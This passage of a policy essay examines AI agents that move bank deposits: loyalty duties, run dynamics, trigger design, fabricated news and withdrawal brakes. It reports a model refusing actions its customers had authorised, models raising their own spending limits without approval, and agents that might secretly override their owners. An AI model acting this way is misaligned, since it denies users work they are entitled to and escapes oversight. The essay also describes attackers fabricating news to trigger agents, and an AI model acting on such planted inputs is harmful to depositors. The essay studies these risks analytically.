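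Depositors in the insolvent bank do face a prisoner's dilemma. Withdrawing pays more in every row, yet the 80 depositors would get 90 cents each if they all waited and only 76 cents on average if they all ran. If their agents promised each other to wait, the promise would be fragile, because each owner would gain if her own agent broke it.

An agent's loyalty to its depositor therefore conflicts with the stability of the banking system when the bank is insolvent, and also when the bank is sound but the agent expects others to leave. The case for waiting is weaker at an insolvent bank, because waiting would not make it solvent and the depositor would take on a loss that someone else might have borne. At a sound bank, each agent that waits helps prevent an avoidable loss.

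### What the law requires of providers

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is legally bound to act in another person's interest. Human agents owe this duty to the person who hired them, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains. The duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026).

The companies that provide AI agents might owe users a duty of loyalty, but the law is unsettled and their contracts weigh against it. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four left users to bear the risk of relying on the product, and none accepted a duty of loyalty. Paying for a better version generally didn't change these terms.

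American banking regulators have little power over depositors' agents. Phillips pointed out that the law on brokered deposits regulates the banks that take them, not the brokers. Another statute covers companies that provide services to banks, but a depositor's agent serves the bank's customer.

British rules may reach further. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A company whose agent moves money may need authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Regulated firms must also avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. A firm that secretly kept a customer's uninsured money in a bank it expected to fail would struggle to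 meet those requirements.

Model rules from the European Law Institute, an association of jurists, treat digital assistants as tools, not legal agents. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* reports that Sophia Tang of Wuhan University doubted that this approach really departed from agency law. If the assistant is only a tool, a withdrawal it makes is presumably the customer's own act, and any duty to her must come from her contract or from consumer law.

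### Proposals for loyal AI

*AI loyalty*, the paper that introduced the term, defined AI systems as loyal to the degree that their designers minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and put users first. *Consumer Agents* (2026) suggested that the law may need to impose a fiduciary duty on some services that act for consumers, because people may trust them too much or be unable to judge their work. *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called for that duty to cover both an agent's developer and the company that offers it to the public, especially in finance and health care.

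Greenwood preferred contracts in which a provider promises specific behaviour that others can check, such as disclosing any payment that influences a recommendation. He gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a contract of this kind and tested it on 47 scenarios. Another model, acting as judge, passed 33 of GPT-4o mini's 40 answers in consumer cases and all seven in business cases. In some of the failures, GPT-4o mini refused to do things the customer had authorised. An agent with that fault might fail to withdraw its owner's money during a run. The model passed all three scenarios that tested whether a seller's payments swayed it, but three are too few to show that it would be loyal in a crisis.

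Most of these proposals aim to stop providers from putting their own profits first. Lange (2026) stated the duty more broadly in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*: a fiduciary may not put its own interests or a third party's ahead of the customer's. A provider that cannot remove a conflict of interest or keep it from affecting decisions has to stop the activity. Lange was writing about long-term relationships with AI assistants, not bank runs, but other depositors are third parties too. By this standard, an agent that held back a withdrawal to protect them would seem disloyal unless its owner had agreed.

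*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also favours loyalty to the user, unless that would mean breaking the law. An agent would therefore have to obey a legal limit on withdrawals, but its provider's own concern for the banking system would not justify holding back a withdrawal.

### The case for strict loyalty

A customer who lets software move all her savings has to trust it when she isn't watching. If she suspects that it will hold back in a crisis, she has a reason to withdraw the money herself at the first rumour, which she could ignore if she trusted the software to get her out in time. Depositors could therefore be more nervous with software that might secretly hold back than with software that has a reputation for loyalty.

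Providers could also abuse secret instructions. A company can give a language model instructions that users never see. *AI Agents and the Law* considered this a possible breach of loyalty when those instructions conflict with the user's own. A bank could pay a provider to keep deposits where they are, and the provider could call this protecting the financial system. In *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa, thought agents already serve the platform that owns them, not the consumer. He wanted banks to become the trusted stewards of customers' data, but warned that customers would lose trust in a bank's own agent too if it put the bank's revenue first.

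If agents had a built-in goal of keeping deposits in place for the public good, governments might also be tempted to exploit it. A finance ministry could decide that the public good meant propping up a state-owned bank or keeping money in the country.

An agent that holds back from withdrawing also has to judge whether the bank is sound and whether waiting will make any difference. If it is wrong, its owner could lose all her uninsured money without saving anyone else. We don't expect a lawyer to drop a client's claim because paying it would ruin the other side. Bankruptcy law deals with that problem by restraining all the creditors together. Withdrawal brakes could restrain depositors in the same way, without asking any agent to work against its owner.

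### The case for restraint

An agent that waits during a run is still loyal to its customer if she chose that rule in advance. If the example bank's depositors could set one rule for all their agents before any rumour started, none of them would know her future place in the queue. If everyone runs, she can expect 76 cents. If only the 20 who need cash leave, she gets $1.05 at the sound bank and 90 cents at the insolvent one. Even a depositor who cared only about her own money would therefore choose waiting as the default, and her agent would be following her wishes when it waited.

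This argument is weaker for a customer who expects her agent to be among the fastest. She hopes to withdraw a full dollar in a run on the insolvent bank, so she would prefer a run to waiting for 90 cents.

The rule also works only if enough depositors adopt it. If 30 depositors' agents wait while the other 70 withdraw from the sound bank, the 70 get their full dollar, but the 30 get only 30 cents each, when they could have expected 76 cents by joining the run. At least 72 depositors must stay for the bank to repay them in full, so a sensible default would depend on how many others were bound by it. The coalition in Fu and colleagues' experiment, whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, worked partly this way.

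Restraint would also protect people who had no say in the decision. Suppose 40 other depositors are leaving the sound bank. If an agent also withdraws its owner's money, she gains 10 cents, but the bank has to sell more loans at a loss to pay her, and the 59 depositors who stay lose 60 cents in total. Borrowers may also suffer if the bank calls in their loans.

Breeden was talking about agents that trade in financial markets when she raised the idea that agents' goals could include the public interest. She offered it as something for central banks to explore, along with market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches, but did not recommend it.

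A simple version for deposits would have the agent count each dollar that other depositors lose as λ dollars lost by its owner. Paying her $1 early means selling loans that would have repaid $1.50, so the depositors as a group lose 50 cents. If she gains g by leaving, the others lose 0.5 + g between them. The agent therefore stays if

λ ≥ g/(0.5 + g).

| Others leaving the sound bank | Owner's gain from leaving (g) | Others' total loss | Lowest λ at which the agent stays |
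|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0.10 | $0.60 | 0.17 |
| 60 | $0.40 | $0.90 | 0.44 |
| 70 | $0.70 | $1.20 | 0.58 |

With λ at 0.2, the agent would wait through a small run but leave in a large one. Even in the small run, waiting would cost the owner $1 million if each depositor had $10 million in the bank instead of $1.

The idea that an agent should put the wider system before its user is easier to defend for trading, where many firms hold licences and already accept rules that protect the market. Depositors have no general duty to leave their money in a bank they distrust, and it is hard to see why using an agent should give them one.

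### One provider with 30 per cent of the deposits

The owner of a single small agent can fairly say that the bank would have failed anyway, but a provider whose agents manage 30 of the sound bank's 100 deposits cannot. If ten other customers withdraw for ordinary reasons and everyone else stays, the remaining 90 depositors, including the provider's 30, get about $1.04 each. If the provider also moves its 30 customers out, they get $1 each and the 60 who remain get 90 cents each.

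The provider's decision destroys $10 of value, of which its own customers lose $1.33 and people who never hired it lose $8.67. The provider's agents would also help cause the bank failure it forecast by acting on that forecast.

The provider has some reason to wait, because its customers lose about 4 cents each if it causes a sound bank to fail. But if it waits and the other 60 depositors run, its customers get only 30 cents each, when it could have got them a dollar each by going first. Waiting is better for them only if the chance of such a run is below about 6 per cent. For a single small depositor in the same position, the limit is about 4 per cent. So even a very large provider that cares only about its own customers would be almost as quick to leave as a small one.

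A provider's customers may also be competing with one another. If the provider waits until 60 other depositors have been paid, the bank can pay only 16 of the provider's 30 customers. The provider could choose those 16 at random or by who signed up first, or it could charge for places at the front. It would be fairer to withdraw 53 cents on the dollar for each customer. On average they would get the same as in a random draw, but none would lose everything. Trustees generally have to treat their beneficiaries impartially, which favours equal shares. Lange left conflicts between users to later work.

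A related problem is how the provider may use its customers' information. It sees the first withdrawal orders before anyone outside the bank does. If it uses them to warn its other customers, their agents might withdraw money before the customer whose order prompted the warning can. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* argued that a fiduciary agent must not use a customer's information in ways that harm her. Taken literally, this would stop the provider from letting one customer's withdrawal trigger another's.

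Thirty per cent would be a very large share for one provider. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026) reports that research for the FCA suggested only about a fifth of British adults may be likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they have set. A bank like SVB would be more exposed than most, because its customers are concentrated in one industry and might all choose the same agent on the same investors' advice.

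### Whether providers may agree on triggers

Several smaller providers might want to agree on when their agents withdraw, but competition law makes this risky. America's Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty restrict agreements between competitors that harm competition. Providers could compete on how quickly their agents protect deposits. An agreement to leave a named bank together might also look like a boycott.

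If providers agreed on withdrawal triggers, financial stability might not be a good enough defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. EU law can exempt an agreement if consumers get a fair share of its benefits and it meets other conditions. Providers might argue that sparing customers a needless run is such a benefit, but it is uncertain how a court would treat the agreement.

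Providers would be safer if each independently followed a regulator's published guidance, and safest if the law required the rule. In Britain, the competition authority and the FCA could advise providers together. Both belong to a forum of digital regulators that recently issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026).

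A lawful agreement between providers could still be dangerous if it gave every agent the same trigger for withdrawing, because the agents could then all withdraw at once. An agreement on when agents will wait would be more useful.

### Disclosure, opt-outs and switching

A customer cannot consent to a default she doesn't know about. Stanford HAI said agent providers had no requirements or standard methods for disclosing their conflicts of interest. Lange's version of fiduciary duty would require a provider to tell customers about material changes before making them, so the provider would have to announce an update that made its agents slower to withdraw money from a bank. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, has discussed independent audits and "algorithmic nutrition labels" for shopping agents, according to National Law Review's *The End of Shopping?*. A label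 on a deposit-managing agent could state whether the agent ever delays a withdrawal for the sake of other depositors.

If a large provider published the exact point at which its agents withdraw, every other depositor would have a reason to withdraw just before then, which could make a run more likely. A published promise to wait might have the opposite effect if people believed it.

Letting customers opt out of waiting respects their choice, but those who opt out would probably be the large uninsured depositors, whose money matters most in a run. If the owners of 29 of the example bank's 100 deposits opted out, they could push it past its tipping point even if everyone else waited.

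Customers could also switch to a more aggressive agent. In the example, an agent that leaves a sound bank too early costs its owner 5 cents on the dollar, which she may never notice, while one that stays in a failing bank could lose all her uninsured money. Lewis Silkin cited a survey in which 60 per cent of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake. If depositors are as unforgiving, competition will favour agents that leave early.

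Certification might add to that pressure by giving the highest rating to the agents that withdraw fastest. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion in which participants disagreed about whether a loyal agent should merely do no harm or must actively advance the consumer's interests. Some favoured three tiers of loyalty, and others a single standard. An agent that waited with other depositors might meet a do-no-harm standard, but it would probably fail the stricter one unless its owner had agreed to wait.

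## How to set the conditions on which an agent withdraws

A provider could judge each design for a withdrawal trigger by two numbers, since a rating that rewards only speed leaves out much of what makes a trigger good or bad. One is the customer's expected loss, counting both what she loses by staying in a failing bank and what it costs her to leave a sound one. The other is the largest share of a bank's deposits that would leave in any hour if all its customers used that design.

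Suppose a company has $1 million at one bank, $750,000 of it above the insurance limit. Alarms about the bank are right one time in ten. When an alarm is right, the bank stops paying at some moment in the next ten hours, with every moment equally likely, and uninsured money still there loses 20 cents on the dollar. When an alarm is false, moving the money costs the company $2,000 in failed payments and staff time. If the company ignores every alarm, it loses 0.1 × 0.2 × $750,000, or $15,000, per alarm on average. If it always leaves at once, it loses 0.9 × $2,000, or $1,800.

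The outflow calculation uses the bank with 100 depositors and assumes that insurance covers 60 cents of each dollar. In the threshold model, every agent withdraws at a severity of 60, feedback (k) is 40, and one announcement raises the severity to 70.

Deposit networks already spread large balances across banks, and Fu and colleagues tested promises to wait. Nobody seems to have tested the other designs on deposits, so the claims about them below are inferred from the model and these invented figures.

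### Moving less money

The agent could keep every balance under the insurance limit before trouble starts. With $250,000 at each of four banks, the company's agent would have almost no reason to move money out of fear. But the company would have three more accounts to run, and it might breach a loan that requires it to bank in one place. The example bank would also lose $40 of its $100, though slowly, and the largest depositors would still be partly uninsured.

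A customer who hasn't spread her money across banks can tell the agent to move only the amount above the insurance limit. This is no worse for her than a full withdrawal and usually better, because the account stays open for wages and bills. In the example, it caps the outflow at $40, which is still above the tipping point of $28. The remaining $60 of deposits is backed by only $54 of assets, so the deposit insurer pays $6. At SVB's parent company, the cap would have been 94 per cent of deposits, because that share was uninsured.

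The agent also has to calculate the uninsured amount correctly. A customer with two $200,000 accounts at one bank may have $150,000 uninsured, but an agent that has access to only one of them will calculate that she is fully covered.

### Leaving at different times

A provider could set each threshold from the customer's balance and needs. If U is her uninsured money and c the cost of a needless move, she should leave once the chance of failure exceeds

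c/(c + 0.2U).

If c is $2,000, the threshold is 50 per cent for a company with $10,000 uninsured, 9 per cent for one with $100,000 and 1.3 per cent for one with $750,000. If the last company has to pay its staff from the account tomorrow and a failed payroll would cost it $50,000, its threshold rises to 25 per cent. This design serves customers well, but thresholds vary more across customers than across the money deposited, because the largest depositors all end up with very low thresholds and, at a bank like SVB, hold most of the deposits.

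Random thresholds would separate the money too. Let each agent draw a number between 60 and 100 and move only the uninsured excess when the severity reaches it. The share of deposits that leaves, x, then solves

x = 0.4 × (70 + 40x − 60)/40,

which gives 16.7 per cent. The bank survives this announcement but passes its tipping point at a severity of about 77. If the agents moved whole balances, the same draw would achieve nothing, because the threshold spread would equal the feedback and the bank would empty. An agent must also draw its number once and keep it, since a fresh draw at every check would slowly drain the bank, as happens with models that change their answers.

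Agents could instead keep the threshold of 60 and leave after a random delay of up to ten hours. Or they could stage the withdrawal, moving a tenth of the excess at once and another tenth every hour. Both cut the outflow to $4 an hour, but staging spreads it across the hour only if agents start at different minutes. Otherwise each hour's $4 leaves in the same second. Staging suits a cautious customer better because she has usually withdrawn part of her money by the time the bank stops paying, whereas with a random delay she has withdrawn either everything or nothing.

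| Design | Largest outflow in an hour | Total outflow | Company's average cost per alarm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole balance leaves at 60 | $100 | $100 | $1,800 | Inference |
| Uninsured excess leaves at 60 | $40 | $40 | Up to $1,800 | Inference |
| Excess leaves at a random threshold, 60 to 100 | $16.70 | $16.70 | $9,500 | Inference |
| Excess leaves after a random delay | $4 | $40 | $9,300 | Inference |
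| Excess leaves in ten hourly parts | $4 | $40 | $8,550 | Inference |
| Balances spread in calm times | Near $0 | Near $0 | Near $0, plus extra accounts | Existing practice |

The company's costs are calculated as if the design had no effect on whether the bank survives. This understates the cost in the top row, because the bank can pay only $76 of the $100 and the company might be too late. It overstates the cost of the two slow designs, which take seven hours to reach the tipping point and so may give the bank time to recover. If the alarm was false and the bank disproves it after three hours, only $12 has been withdrawn and the agents can cancel the remaining withdrawals.

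### Why random delays would not last

A customer has no reason to look for a different agent if its current one moves only the excess, but a random delay gives it a reason, because the company would save $7,500 per alarm without the delay.

The temptation to switch to an agent without a delay also grows as more depositors switch. Suppose all 100 depositors have decided to withdraw their whole dollar through agents with random delays. The bank can pay 76 of them, so each expects 76 cents. A depositor who switches to an agent without a delay gets her full dollar and gains 24 cents. Once 50 have switched, the other 50 compete for the remaining 26 payments, and switching is worth 48 cents. Once 75 have switched, it is worth 96 cents. Providers would notice, and they could easily advertise "no waiting". Staged withdrawals and random thresholds have the same weakness.

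A promise to wait is more reliable if the customer cannot break it at the last minute. Fu and colleagues compared three such promises, using software that blocked any withdrawal that broke one, so no depositor could switch to a faster rule. Two were the paid promises and the depositors' coalition described earlier. The third was an unpaid promise, made at the bank's request, that a depositor could leave with one round's notice. With the unpaid promise, the bank survived in 25 of 35 runs, almost as often as with the coalition.

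Trials also succeeded more often when participants committed money early. Where they had committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, 82 per cent of trials succeeded, against 37 per cent where they had committed a tenth or less. Early promises may have caused some of that difference, but models inclined to stay would also promise sooner. The coalition still held when the researchers made the bank weaker, and the bank survived in 15 of 20 trials. These results suggest that a customer using a real agent should agree during calm times to wait before withdrawing in a crisis, and that someone other than the agent should enforce the agreement.

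### Checks before the money moves

An agent could wait to withdraw until independent sources confirm the news. Suppose that, during a rumour, each of three sources has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting that a sound bank is failing and a 20 per cent chance of missing a real failure. An agent that requires two of the three to agree withdraws needlessly 0.7 per cent of the time and catches 90 per cent of real failures, so it does better on both measures than an agent with one source. This improvement depends on the sources making independent errors. Three websites that copy one post count as one source, and a fall in the share price may not be independent confirmation either, because traders may have read the same post.

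Other depositors' posts are poor confirmation that a bank is in trouble. Rajan and Ruaño found in simulations of a single bank that closer ties among depositors made runs more likely and faster, even when the bank's finances were unchanged. An agent that counts worried posts as evidence has a higher k.

Official confirmation has a different drawback, because if every agent waits for a notice from the regulator, they will all receive it in the same second. Suchitra Nair, who heads a regulatory strategy centre at the consultancy Deloitte, warned of agents that "react to identical market signals" and rapidly shift deposits, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

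As another check, the agent could ask the customer before moving more than a set amount. Barr wanted consent for every action. Breeden told the Sintra forum that relying on a human for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026). A limit avoids much of that difficulty because few customers have large balances. At the hypothetical bank with $50 billion of deposits, asking 10,000 companies would put people in charge of half the money. If the company in the example answers within ten minutes, the wait costs it about $250 per alarm, but if the question arrives at night and the answer takes five hours, the wait costs $7,500.

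Sending 10,000 finance directors a message asking whether to leave their bank could also do harm, because it is the kind of shared signal that can start a run. The provider also has to decide what happens when a customer doesn't answer. If the agent withdraws after an hour without a reply, the money of everyone who is asleep will be withdrawn at the same time.

The bank or the payment software should enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent isn't enough. BTC-ECHO reported that researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from Circle, a stablecoin company, and that nine of the models could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval. The limit should also apply to the day's total, or an agent could move $90,000 in ten payments of $9,000.

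Finally, an agent needs separate levels for leaving and returning. If it leaves at 60 and returns as soon as the reading falls below 60, and the severity alternates hourly between 58 and 62, $40 will leave the bank twelve times a day. If it returns only below 40, the money leaves once. The gap does not reduce that first outflow, and it keeps deposits away from a bank that has partly recovered. The return level should depend only on the news. If past withdrawals also counted, then with $40 gone and k at 40 they would add 16 points to the reading, and the severity would have to fall below 24 before any money came back.

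### Fabricated news

All these designs assume that the severity reading is reliable, and an attacker can try to change it. The best-known evidence that fabricated news could move deposits is the February 2025 British study mentioned earlier. Say No to Disinfo, a research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, used generative AI to make false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that banks were unsafe. According to Tech Monitor, they polled 500 residents, of whom 33.6 per cent said they were "extremely likely" to move their money and 27.2 per cent "somewhat likely". ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reported that about 80 per cent said they would probably share the content.

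Even if the 500 respondents were a random sample, the true share of "extremely likely" answers could be about four percentage points higher or lower. The larger weakness is that respondents only ticked a box. They did not have to transfer any money and could not look for a denial from the bank. Tech Monitor describes no comparison group that saw ordinary news, so nobody can tell how much of the worry came from the fabrications. The sponsors also urged banks to invest in disinformation specialists, which might benefit firms in their field.

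The study's most quoted figure, that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million, is weaker still. The researchers assumed that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw an average balance of £8,267, for a total of £3.3 million, and that sharing could raise this to £10.7 million. This assumes that people pay as much attention to an advert as they would in a survey. It also assumes that a larger share would withdraw than the third who had said they were extremely likely to. OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns*, an entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, classes this as a hazard because no such run had happened. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the app-based bank Revolut, told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible.

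The study measured people, and agents could do better or worse. The average balance was far below Britain's insurance limit, then £85,000, so an agent that moves only uninsured money would have left it where it was. An agent that counts alarming posts would be easy to fool, since the researchers could generate 1,000 tweets in under a minute. The fake sites in such campaigns imitate real newspapers' sites, so the agent would have to check the site's address as well as the newspaper's name. It would also have to treat repeated versions of one story as a single report.

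An attacker who knows a popular agent's trigger can fabricate just enough evidence to set it off, and one who corrupts a shared risk score reaches every agent that uses the score. Fabrication can also discourage withdrawals. If agents give weight to a bank's own reassurances, the managers of a failing bank have a reason to publish many of them.

### Testing with shared shocks

A provider will not find these problems by testing its agent with one customer at a time. Fu and colleagues concluded that developers should test financial agents together, and a provider could use parts of their simulator to do this before release.

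The provider would set up a mock bank and a thousand copies of its agent, matching its customers' mix of balances and default settings. Fu and colleagues chose a bank that survives if depositors stay and can fail if they don't, because they would learn nothing from one that always survives. All the agents would then receive one shock at the same moment, such as accurate news of a large loss, a fabricated story, a payments outage, a wrong score from a data supplier or a regulator's notice. Some of the mock depositors should use simpler agents that leave immediately, as some real customers will.

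The tests would produce the two numbers from the start of this section. The provider would need both, because an agent that never withdraws passes every test with false news but also leaves its owner's cash in the bank when the bank really is failing. The provider would also need many different stories, because even if 300 fabricated stories cause no mass withdrawal, the true rate at which such stories cause one could still be about 1 per cent.

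Tests also need to cover faults. When a model's answer made no sense, Fu's software recorded a zero probability of withdrawing, so that depositor stayed. A provider likewise has to decide whether agents that lose their data feed should stay or withdraw. If they withdraw by default, a broken feed could start a run.

British authorities have begun related work. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests of market shocks triggered by automated systems (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank of England was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee has also asked for more work on agents in payments, a topic closer to deposits (Bank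 of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

### What providers could log and report

For each withdrawal, a provider could log the news the agent received, its source and when it arrived, how severe the agent judged it to be, the threshold for withdrawing, the version of the model and its instructions, and whether the customer approved. Fu and colleagues kept records of this kind. Because a language model may not give the same answer twice, they checked their results by feeding the recorded decisions back through the simulator. An investigator could do the same after a real run to find out whether agents caused it or were only present.

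Before a run, supervisors would need to know how much money would leave each bank if the news got slightly worse. A provider could report the total deposits whose withdrawal thresholds lie within, say, five points of the current reading, and the most that could leave in an hour. If a model works from a loose request with no numerical threshold, the provider would have to estimate one from its tests. No single provider can calculate the total for the whole bank. If four providers each manage $10 of the example bank's deposits with a trigger at 60, each sees a possible outflow well below the tipping point, but together they could withdraw $40.

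The reports would have to stay confidential, since publishing the triggers could start a run. American regulators would probably need new powers to demand the reports.

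## Slowing or stopping withdrawals

A withdrawal brake is any rule that delays, limits or suspends withdrawals. A customer can avoid a delay built into her agent by switching to another agent, but not one that her bank or government imposes on every depositor. If the bank with 100 depositors stopped paying after the twentieth withdrawal, it would keep all $80 of its good loans, and the remaining depositors would eventually get $1.05 each. But some of them need their money this week, and other depositors may hurry to withdraw if they expect the brake.

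| Brake | Who would impose it | What it depends on | How long it lasts | Wages and bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | Government or bank regulator | An official's judgement | Days | Stop, unless depositors get an allowance |
| Daily limit | Bank, or government in a crisis | Each customer's withdrawals that day | Permanent, or months to years | Small bills continue, large payrolls need an exemption |
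| Notice period | Bank, by contract | The customer's request | A week or more | Continue from a separate current account |
| Delay on large transfers | Bank or payment network | The customer's total for the day | About one business day | Continue if ordered in advance |
| Holding back part of a balance | Law or contract | Share of the balance withdrawn | Weeks | Continue until the last part of the balance |
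| Cap on a safe asset | Central bank or regulator | The customer's holding of that asset | Permanent | Continue |
| Agent-only limit | Bank | Orders that come from software | Permanent | Continue if the customer pays by hand |

### A promise that is hard to keep

Diamond and Dybvig showed that a bank can prevent a run by promising to stop paying once it has served everyone who normally needs cash. In Diamond's example, 25 of the 100 depositors need cash early and get 1.28 each. If the bank is certain to stop after paying 25 people, the other 75 will get 1.813 each by waiting, whatever anyone else does. They have no reason to withdraw early, so the bank never has to stop paying.

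The promise works only if the bank knows how many people need cash, and it cannot calm depositors at an insolvent bank. If the 100-depositor bank's loans will repay only 90 cents on the dollar, stopping after 20 withdrawals leaves 90 cents for each of the other 80 depositors, who would all rather have been among the first 20. Stopping would still limit the damage, because the bank would not have to sell loans at a loss.

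Ennis and Keister (2007), in *Commitment and Equilibrium Bank Runs*, asked whether the authorities would keep a promise to stop withdrawals once a run had started. If 25 of 100 depositors have withdrawn in a panic, only about six of them needed the cash. About 19 of the 75 still waiting need it just as much, and they would get nothing if withdrawals stopped completely. Authorities who care about these people will let withdrawals continue but pay each person less.

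In Diamond's example, after paying 1.28 each to 25 people, the bank has 68 left for the other 75. At best, it can then pay about 1.16 to each person who needs cash and 1.64 to each who waits. A patient depositor who foresees this still prefers 1.64 to 1.28, so she waits and no run starts.

Now suppose the depositors are much more averse to risk (with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 10 instead of 2). The bank gives them more insurance by promising 1.53 to those who leave early and 1.64 to those who wait. If the first 25 withdrawals are part of a run, the best the bank can do for everyone else is 1.26 now or 1.35 later. A patient depositor who expects a run would rather rush for 1.53 than wait for 1.35. This assumes the run ends when the bank cuts its payments. In Ennis and Keister's model, the run can also continue through further cuts until nearly everyone has withdrawn.

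*Bank Runs and Institutions* (2009) found that freezing all remaining deposits is usually not the best response to a run, because it causes serious hardship for some people. A government may instead ask depositors to prove that they need money urgently. AI agents would make that harder to administer, since they could file thousands of plausible claims in a minute.

### Argentina, Cyprus and Greece

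Argentina announced a suspension of withdrawals after a run in late November 2001, but still let each depositor withdraw a fixed amount each week. Some depositors also got court orders for their whole balance. According to Ennis and Keister, a substantial share of deposits left the banks after the suspension began.

Cyprus closed its banks for nearly two weeks in March 2013 while it negotiated an international rescue. When the banks reopened, customers could withdraw €300 a day in cash, and companies needed documents or official approval for larger payments abroad. The government removed the last restrictions in April 2015.

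Greece closed its banks for three weeks from 29 June 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day, later changed to €420 a week. The last controls ended in September 2019. Households and companies had already withdrawn roughly a quarter of their deposits in the first half of 2015. Some feared controls and others feared that Greece would leave the euro, and it is hard to tell how much each fear contributed to the withdrawals.

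Greeks could still pay by card and transfer money to one another, so many wages and bills went through. The government could allow this because it was trying to stop people from taking cash or sending money abroad, and a payment from one Greek bank to another kept the money inside the Greek banking system. In a run on a single bank, however, depositors move their money to other banks in the same country. Limits on withdrawals from that bank have to cover those transfers, and a rent payment looks much like a transfer of savings to a safer bank.

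An authority might therefore exempt payments to employees, tax offices and established suppliers, and slow only transfers to the customer's own accounts elsewhere. A company could still avoid the delay by paying its parent company or its lawyer, but it would have to arrange that in advance.

### Investors who ran ahead of the gate

Fear that withdrawals will be restricted can also start a run. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) extends Diamond and Dybvig's model to investors who learn that a fund's assets may have lost value and will soon find out by how much. In some cases, these investors would wait for the news if they could be sure of getting their money afterwards, but they withdraw before it arrives if the fund might suspend withdrawals (close its gate).

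The company in the earlier example loses $2,000 if it moves its money unnecessarily and $50,000 if it cannot pay its staff. If a gate would make it miss a payroll, it should withdraw its money as soon as it thinks a gate is more than 4 per cent likely, even if it expects to get every dollar back.

American money-market funds tested this theory. Prime funds, which lend to banks and companies for short periods, suffered a run in 2008. From October 2016, a new rule let a prime fund suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2 per cent, if its weekly liquid assets (roughly what it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 per cent of its total assets. Two of the five commissioners at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the funds' regulator, had voted against the reform. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw as a suspension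 became more likely.

Investors rushed to leave money market funds in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that prime funds for institutions lost $96 billion, or about 30 per cent of their assets, in two weeks. A fund whose share of liquid assets was 6.5 percentage points lower than another's lost an extra 0.9 per cent of its assets a day, equal to a third of the average daily outflow. The effect was stronger among funds with less than 40 per cent in liquid assets, which were closest to the threshold for restricting withdrawals. In normal times, a fund's share of liquid assets had no measurable effect on outflows.

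Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether investors were simply avoiding funds that were short of cash. If so, investors should have cared even more about the assets a fund could turn into cash within a day. Those figures were also public and had no connection with gates, but they had no effect on outflows. The researchers also looked at 2008, when prime funds lost a similar share of their assets but had no gates. The link between outflows and weekly liquid assets was then about a seventh as strong, and it did not get stronger near 30 per cent.

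Cipriani and La Spada's *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (2020) provides more convincing evidence. It compares dollar funds based outside America that served the same investors, some with the same kind of gate and others exempt. The exempt funds lost 1.3 percentage points less of their assets a day, a difference of about 13 points over ten business days.

*Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress*, published by the BIS, found that large investors withdrew from prime funds in March 2020 whether or not the funds' assets were liquid. That weakens the claim that investors were closely watching the 30 per cent line, though it does not explain why exempt funds did better. The data also cannot show what happens after a gate closes, because the only fund that fell below 30 per cent imposed neither a gate nor a fee.

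The Investment Company Institute (ICI), the funds' trade body, changed its emphasis after March 2020. In 2014, its paper *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* answered the theory of pre-emptive runs by quoting Yogi Berra on the difference between theory and practice. After March 2020, its *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around* reported that investors had become more likely to redeem as a fund's liquid assets approached 35 per cent.

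In July 2023 the SEC (2023) abolished the gates and removed the link between liquid assets and fees. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 per cent, according to Davis Polk's *SEC adopts money market fund reforms*. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee to investors who withdraw on a day when net withdrawals exceed 5 per cent of the fund, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is trivial. Investors can see the trigger for this fee too, so those who expect heavy withdrawals tomorrow have a reason to withdraw today.

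Published thresholds also change how banks behave. Regulators want banks to use their liquid assets in a crisis, but *Rethinking Bank Liquidity* (Fuster and Fuhrer, 2026) reported that banks almost never let their liquidity ratio fall below the required 100 per cent, because doing so would look bad. If that ratio also triggered a withdrawal brake, banks would have even more reason to hold on to liquid assets they were supposed to use.

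### Whether agents would see a gate coming

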